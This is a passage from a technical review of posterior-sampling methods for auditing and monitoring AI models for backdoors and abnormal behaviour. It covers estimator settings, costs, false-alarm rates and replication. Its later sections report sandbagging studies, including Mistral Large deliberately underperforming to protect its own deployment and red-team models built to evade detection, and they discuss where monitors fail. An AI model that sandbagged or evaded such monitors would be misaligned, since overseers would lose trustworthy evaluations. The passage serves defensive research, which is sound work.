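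Chen and Murfet prove that, under certain assumptions about the model, estimates of the local learning coefficient barely respond to modes below some threshold size. The estimate then describes the model as if it had learned from a simplified version of the data. This could also explain why sampling gives sensible results when w* is not an exact minimum of the loss, because w* can behave like a minimum for the simplified data.

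The resolution depends on nβ. As a rough calculation, suppose a pattern affects one token in 10,000, and losing the pattern raises the network's loss on that token by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.0005. At nβ = 30, the posterior makes the network without the pattern 0.985 times as probable as the original, so the sampler moves freely to networks without the pattern. At nβ = 72,000, the factor is e^(−36), and the sampler almost never reaches such networks.

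Raising nβ step by step might help an auditor tell a backdoor from a rare but legitimate skill, though nobody seems to have tried it. If the skill appears in the sampling data, a large enough nβ will heavily penalise weights that lose it, so the loss on the legitimate cases should steady. The loss on triggered inputs should keep fluctuating if the backdoor never fires on that data, because losing it then carries no penalty at any nβ. The test is harder to run at larger nβ, which requires smaller steps and longer chains.

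Urdshals and colleagues agree that temperature controls resolution but say that its effect is not yet fully understood. Estimates in their models were unstable at β = 1/log n, the value with a theoretical basis. They therefore compared only checkpoints of the same model at the same settings, and assumed that temperature would not distort those comparisons.

### Influence scores and the detector

Kreer and colleagues found that, on images, their influence scores predicted the results of retraining about equally well over a wide range of sampler settings. On language models the scores are more sensitive to these settings, and the settings' effect is poorly understood. EK-FAC worked well with its default settings in their tests, but their own method needs a search for good settings, which they acknowledge can take longer than computing the scores.

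Even though the results on images were stable, individual scores may have changed. Two sets of scores can order the retraining outcomes equally well but differ on which training image matters most. For example, the image groups that Adam and colleagues found depended on γ.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also report stable detection over wide ranges of their sampling settings, which is useful to an auditor who has no labelled backdoors to tune on. They used the same settings in all their image tests, and this is more convincing than a sweep on a single network.

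However, the stability may simply reflect the prior's dominance at these settings, described earlier. With γ = 10,000 and nβ = 100, the precision in a direction with curvature 1 is 10,100. It falls to 10,010 at nβ = 10 and rises to 11,000 at nβ = 1,000, so a hundredfold change in nβ alters the variance by less than 10%. Changing γ over this range would rescale all the variances together, which leaves correlations almost unchanged.

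An auditor can check whether a detector depends on posterior sampling by setting nβ to zero, as Gordon and colleagues did for susceptibilities. If the detector works equally well, the result doesn't depend on how well SGLD samples the posterior, which would make it easier to reproduce.

### From one checkpoint to the next

Monitoring a model during training requires scores that change only when the model does. Urdshals and colleagues found that the local learning coefficient rose smoothly over training for Pythia models with at least 160 million weights, but not for the three smaller ones. The estimate for Pythia-14M at step 90,000 was so large that they left it out of most comparisons. They suspect that training had become unstable, and they excluded all later checkpoints for the same reason. A sudden jump could be an early sign of trouble in training, or the sampler could have failed. An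 auditor would need another measurement, such as repeated chains at a smaller step size, to tell which.

Some changes in the estimated coefficient between checkpoints give information that training accuracy does not. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with a squared activation function to add numbers modulo 53. These networks first memorise the training examples and only much later learn a rule that works on new ones, a delay known as grokking. The coefficient was estimated from training data alone. Averaged over 100 random seeds, it rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved, while accuracy on the training examples hardly changed. The curves were similar for other primes, network widths, learning rates and weight decays.

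That experiment is also encouraging about retrained models, but its result is an average over seeds. The settings also fell short of full sampling. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and γ = 5, plain SGLD needs 4,000 steps for the influence of its starting point to fade in a flat direction. Each chain ran for only 700, so it would have reached about 30% of the final variance there. Using the same chain length for every checkpoint keeps this error roughly constant, which is another reason a trend can be right when the individual values are wrong.

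Even with fixed settings, the estimated coefficient can change while the network still computes the same function. In parts of a network followed by normalisation, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged but divides the curvature by four. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction whose curvature drops from 10 to 2.5 contributes 0.10 to the estimate instead of 0.25. Urdshals and colleagues found a related problem when they added Gaussian noise to weights. Models with higher coefficients generally tolerated less noise if the noise was proportional to each weight, but the relation was less clear when every weight received equal noise. They think changes in the size of the weights during training are probably part of the reason. The localised posterior's prior also treats every weight alike, so auditors should track the size of the weights along with the scores.

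Comparisons between models of different sizes are even riskier. Urdshals and colleagues reduced the step size from 10⁻³ for the smallest Pythia model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, and halved the number of steps. With plain SGLD, the chains would reach the full variance in flat directions for the smallest model and 9% of it for the largest. They used a preconditioned sampler, which changes these figures by an unknown amount, but there is no reason to expect the remaining error to be the same for every size.

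Sampling error also limits what an auditor can conclude from a small change. If two checkpoints' scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.2, their difference has a standard error of 0.28. Using the same minibatches and random noise at both checkpoints could reduce this by making the errors correlated. A correlation of 0.9 would lower it to 0.09. This works only while the two chains respond to the noise in similar ways, and it doesn't show whether either score is right.

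### Choosing the settings

An auditor who tries many settings and reports the best one will overstate how well the method works. If a detector is useless, with a true AUROC of 0.5, and each test of it has a random error of 0.05, the best of 50 independent tests would typically reach 0.61. Choosing between versions of a score has the same effect. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.026 for their best online variant against the best rival method. A simple correction for the three online variants raises it to about 0.08. The p-value for their offline variant was 0.00002, which would still be very small after such a correction.

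It is better to choose the settings on a case where the answer is known, but that case has to resemble the audit. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) tuned a sampler on two-layer linear networks, whose learning coefficients can be calculated from a formula. The tuned estimates averaged 99% of the true values. This shows that suitable settings exist, but not that anyone could find them without knowing the answer. The networks were also easy to rank. Multiplying the hidden width by the rank of the target ordered 14 of them slightly better than sampling did, with a rank correlation of 0.99 compared with 0.98 for sampling.

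Shirodkar and Narayanan then tested transformers trained on modular addition, using four widths and 30 seeds for each width. Among the 101 that learned to generalise, the estimated coefficient did not change consistently with width, even with nine times as much sampling. They present this as an advantage of their own measure, which is calculated from the spectra of activations and gradients and does vary with width. But nobody knows the true coefficients of these transformers, so the flat result could be correct. Cullen and colleagues found that the coefficient grew in proportion to width in their two-layer networks on the same task, as their formula predicts. The architectures differ too much for either result to refute the other.

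When the correct answer is unknown, an auditor can still reject settings at which the chains disagree. One test requires a small coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the chains' estimates divided by their mean. Another is the R-hat limit of 1.01 described earlier. Chains that have barely moved can pass both tests. If the rise in loss comes from a million similar directions, its random variation is only about 0.14% of its average. Every chain would then give almost the same learning coefficient, even if each had covered only a tenth of the variance it should.

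A chain that is still spreading has a higher loss in its second half than in its first, so comparing the two halves can reveal the problem. Doubling the chain's length is a stronger check. The estimate and the individual coupling scores should then stay the same within their errors. The coefficient of variation is less useful for a correlation whose true value is near zero, because it divides by the mean and so makes even a precise score look unstable. For correlations, the auditor should set a limit on the standard error instead.

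A sensible order is to discard settings that fail these checks, choose among the rest on a model with planted behaviour, and then fix everything before looking at the model under audit. If several settings pass and give different answers, the auditor should report all of them, because reporting only one would hide that the conclusion depends on the choice.

### Who has repeated the results

Much of this research comes from one network of collaborators around Timaeus, a research organisation, and the University of Melbourne. Urdshals and colleagues include several Timaeus researchers and a co-author from the UK AI Security Institute. Lyons Keenan and colleagues work at Melbourne and thank Zach Furman, a co-author of the Bayesian influence function paper, for discussions and feedback. They extended that paper's method to a new task, which is useful evidence, but they did not repeat its retraining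 experiments.

The local learning coefficient has the best independent support. Cullen and colleagues, who work at universities in Pisa, London, Oxford and Dresden and list no connection with Timaeus, confirmed that the coefficient tracks the onset of generalisation. They also cite a 2023 hackathon project by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob with similar results. However, their code uses Timaeus's software package, DevInterp, so their result is better evidence that the idea holds on new networks than that the code is correct. Shirodkar and Narayanan, from IIIT Hyderabad, report a partly critical result.

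No group outside this network of researchers seems to have published a replication of the main experiments on Bayesian influence functions, the loss kernel or susceptibilities. A small replication would be feasible, since Kreer and colleagues used a small network and public data for their image experiment, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested public models and have released their code. The most informative replication would use a sampler written from scratch, because shared software could reproduce the original errors.

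### What an audit report should state

Small omissions, such as the step-size convention or the sign of an influence score, can make a result impossible to repeat. A report should therefore give:

- the exact checkpoint, its numerical precision and which weights the sampler varied;
- the data that supplied the gradients, the data on which the losses were recorded, and the sequence length;
- whether the loss is a sum or an average over tokens, and whether it uses true labels or the model's own outputs;
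- nβ, γ and the full update rule, including the preconditioner and its constants;
- the batch size, number of chains, burn-in, draws, steps between draws, random seeds and software version;
- the formula for the score, including its sign and how it combines chains;
- the average loss of the samples compared with the trained model's, and R-hat and standard errors for the individual scores;
- every setting tried, the rule for choosing among them, and the results at the settings not chosen;
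- the threshold for raising an alarm, and the error rates on known cases at that threshold.

Urdshals and colleagues nearly meet this standard for the sampler itself. They list the data, the sequence length of 2,048 tokens, the batch size of 32, the number of chains and steps, and a step size for each model. They also report that one estimate for the 6.9-billion-weight model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. Ten repeats with new seeds would take about 35 GPU-hours, so researchers who leave out error bars for a model of this size could usually have computed them.

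## What separates these tests from monitoring a deployed model?

When Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested their coupling detector on language models, they could spend hours on a few hundred prompts, half of them abnormal. A popular deployed model may produce millions of outputs a day, nearly all of them normal, so computing time and false alarms matter much more.

### The cost of one score

Lyons Keenan and colleagues timed their detector on one H100 GPU, using 1,000 draws. It took about 12 seconds per sample for Gemma 2-2B and 26 for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma, because they need only one forward pass after fitting.

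The 12 and 26 seconds are averages over a batch of 939 prompts, 313 of which were the trusted examples. Dividing the total time by the other 626 gives 18 seconds per tested prompt for Gemma and 39 for Llama.

An auditor can use one run of the chain for many outputs, because the gradient steps and the losses on trusted examples don't depend on the output under test. But each new output still has to pass through all 1,000 sampled copies of the network. Storing those copies for a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Without stored copies, the auditor has to rerun the chain. For a single new prompt on Gemma, that would take about five minutes, if a gradient takes as long as three forward passes and small batches run as efficiently as large ones. Such a detector could review outputs afterwards, but it could hardly check a reply before sending it to a waiting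 user.

Using fewer draws would make the detector faster. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, 250 draws worked nearly as well as 1,750, and using 250 would cut the time per image from 120 milliseconds to about 15. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report no such comparison for language models. Even if 250 draws were enough for Gemma, the detector would still be about 30 times slower than the activation-based ones.

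The detector can also miss brief abnormal behaviour in long outputs, because it averages the loss over every token in a reply. If an AI agent does something abnormal in 50 tokens of a 10,000-token transcript, those tokens carry only 0.5% of the weight in the average. Recording the loss for each token would avoid this, but the auditor would have far more scores to check for false alarms.

### Why the Pythia speed-up does not carry over

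The hundredfold speedup over EK-FAC that Kreer and colleagues found on the largest Pythia models looks more promising. Both methods used four A100 GPUs and the same peak memory.

EK-FAC needs a lot of computation before the first query, because it has to fit its approximation of the curvature, here to a million text samples. The approximation takes up 41 GiB on disk for Pythia-2.8B, and later queries can reuse it. Sampling has no fitting stage, but the number of forward passes grows with the number of queries. Kreer and colleagues conclude that EK-FAC is more efficient for many queries, and sampling for a few queries or for token-level scores. Monitoring involves a constant stream of queries, so sampling's hundredfold advantage comes from a different situation.

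### The largest models sampled so far

The largest model that anyone appears to have sampled for these scores is the reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. For the 27-billion-parameter version, Wang and colleagues reused the smaller model's data weights instead of sampling. K3 is about 300 times as large as the 9-billion-parameter model.

In a review of its work in 2024, Timaeus said it planned to scale sampling to models with tens of billions of weights in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. It said that a few hundred draws over a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements, even in large models. Its rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample from its local posterior, although sampling needs more memory.

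A chain that runs smoothly may still sample the wrong region. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) computed nearly 50,000 SGLD estimates for different components and checkpoints. The chains moved the weights well outside the region the paper treats as local, so it interprets the results as responses to larger disturbances rather than properties of the immediate neighbourhood. An auditor should measure how far the weights have moved before attributing a score to the deployed model.

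Scoring large datasets also takes a lot of computation. For Pythia-1.4B, Gordon and colleagues used 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days, or at most 4,800 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues' study took about 2,000 chip-hours for 74,508 answer pairs. They mention another project that trained reward models on 26 million pairs. At the same rate, scoring all of those would take about 700,000 chip-hours, so an auditor would have to choose a subset.

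### False alarms when abnormal outputs are rare

Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is abnormal, and a detector flags 95% of abnormal outputs and 1% of normal ones. In a million outputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 abnormal ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged outputs, or 0.9%, would be abnormal.

If p is the share of outputs that are abnormal, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

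ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

For half the alarms to be right in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

A high AUROC does not guarantee anything like that. If normal and abnormal scores follow Gaussians of equal width and the AUROC is 0.99, a threshold that catches 95% of abnormal outputs also flags 5% of normal ones.

The published language-model tests are also too small to measure such low rates. With 313 normal prompts, one false alarm gives a rate of 0.3%, and even with none the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 normal prompts with no false alarms. At 26 seconds each, they would take about 220 GPU-hours, a small amount of compute for a developer.

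The auditor also has to choose a threshold. Setting it to flag 5% of trusted examples, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest, would produce about 50,000 false alarms per million outputs. They also suggest adjusting the threshold to recent scores, but if an attack became common, the detector might stop flagging it.

### Coupling scores as a second stage

The table continues the example for the two-stage design described earlier, in which the coupling detector checks only the outputs that a low-compute, activation-based filter flags. It is based on 26 seconds per coupling score and a coupling detector that catches 95% of the abnormal outputs it checks. The "strict" filter catches 95% of abnormal outputs and flags 1% of normal ones, while the "loose" filter catches 99% and flags 10%. The GPU-hours do not include running the filter.

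| Design | Coupling detector's false-alarm rate on the outputs it sees | GPU-hours per million outputs | Final alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1% | 7,222 | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| Strict filter | 1% | 73 | 190 | 47% |
| Strict filter | 20% | 73 | 2,090 | 4.3% |
| Loose filter | 1% | 723 | 1,094 | 8.6% |

With a strict filter, a 1% false-alarm rate makes the coupling detector very useful if the two detectors make independent mistakes. But a normal request on an unusual subject could easily trigger both, and if the coupling detector wrongly flags 20% of the normal outputs that reach it, fewer than one alarm in twenty is correct. The number to measure is therefore the coupling detector's false-alarm rate on outputs that the filter has already flagged, which no one has published.

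According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed filters of this kind, using activation probes as a first check for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

### Offline audits

This method is better suited to auditing selected cases. If investigators have 1,000 suspicious transcripts and 1 in 10 is abnormal, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Scoring all the transcripts would take about 7 GPU-hours at 26 seconds each. Investigators could also use the offline variant because the transcripts are all available at once.

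Scores can also reveal ordinary errors in the data. Of the 77,012 answer pairs that Wang and colleagues started with, 2,504 had identical susceptibilities because the software had cut off the text before the end of the prompt, making the better and worse answers the same. A check for duplicate answers would also have found this, with much less computation.

### Access, trusted examples and updates

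SGLD requires a model's weights and their gradients. If the model is closed, usually only the developer has these, so an outside auditor would need the developer to run the chain or provide secure access to a copy of the model.

The auditor also needs trusted examples, though perhaps not many. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the class-clustered score reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. But those images came from the same dataset as the clean test images, and the trusted and normal prompts in the language-model tests came from a single collection of chats. A deployed model also gets questions about obscure laws and new programming languages, so its trusted set would have to be much broader. Someone would also have to vouch for how the model produced each added answer.

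Every update to the model changes w*, so the auditor has to repeat the sampling and recalibrate the threshold. A new system prompt or tool doesn't change the weights, but it can change what counts as normal behaviour, so the trusted set may need updating too.

Better calibration would not solve the problem of shared weights. If 90% of the variance in an abnormal output's loss comes from the same weight changes that move the losses on trusted examples, the correlation between its loss and theirs can be as high as 0.95. A model that pursues a bad goal using its ordinary knowledge and planning ability might therefore look almost normal.

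### Random noise as a test for hidden ability

A simpler method related to posterior sampling adds random noise to the weights without using the loss, which is the same as setting nβ to zero. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used it in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They expected noise to make an honest model worse, but in a sandbagging model it might disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability. A tester has to be able to change the weights, but doesn't need to see their values or compute gradients.

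They raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, using five random seeds. The largest standard deviation corresponds to γ = 10,000, so this range overlaps the settings of the coupling detector. Their score is the highest accuracy under noise divided by the accuracy without noise. The table gives some of their results.

| Model and test | Why it underperformed | Score when underperforming | Score when trying |
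|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Told to | 10.3 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Told to | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, general knowledge | Told to | 1.56 | 1.03 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Trained to, unless given a password | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Read that a high score would prevent its deployment | 1.52 | 1.08 |

The biggest ratios are less impressive than they look. A ratio of 10.3 means that Phi-3-medium started with an accuracy below 10%, whereas guessing among four answers would give 25%. Noise that only made the model guess at random would therefore raise the ratio to at least 2.5. A model that starts at 90% accuracy can't have a ratio above 1.11.

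Mistral Large is the most interesting case because nobody told or trained it to underperform. It solved 67% of 30 problems, while two noisy copies solved all of them. Its written reasoning included the claim that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment, and the two successful copies produced no such reasoning. The behaviour seems to have relied on ordinary reading and reasoning, so a coupling detector might well have missed it.

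Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) call weight noise unreliable in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a later test with much less encouraging results. A red team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and a blue team tried to identify which ones did. The blue team classified one of the five correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models. The researchers tried weight noise only afterwards, when they already knew which models sandbagged. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If the ratios followed Gaussians, the AUROC would be only about 0.66.

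The two results are compatible. Taylor and colleagues saw ratios of about 2 in models that had only been told to sandbag, but their red team designed its models to escape detection. One of these learned to imitate a weaker model's output probabilities. Both sandbagging models came from Llama 3.3 70B, so other models might respond differently.

Fine-tuning worked better than noise. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, although it sometimes improved honest models too. Sampling might improve on plain noise, since gradients from trusted data would discourage weight changes that damage normal abilities, but neither study tested this.

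### Hidden objectives and developers' safety assessments

Taylor and colleagues based their game on one that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which auditors investigated a model with a planted hidden objective. The methods that Taylor and colleagues list trying during and after their own game do not include a score from posterior sampling. The first phase did not allow gradients, so SGLD would have been against the rules.

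Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested backdoors and "quirky" rules, which are much simpler than hidden objectives. None of the sampling studies discussed so far reports a test on a planted objective, or a developer's use of such a score in a published safety assessment. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because developers do not publish all their internal tests. Timaeus described two projects with the UK AI Security Institute, but they concern whether good test results come from memorisation and how far someone could compress stolen weights.

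Taylor and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could try the coupling detector on them now. The main obstacle would be finding trusted examples, because the blue team had no set of tasks on which it could be sure the models were not sandbagging.
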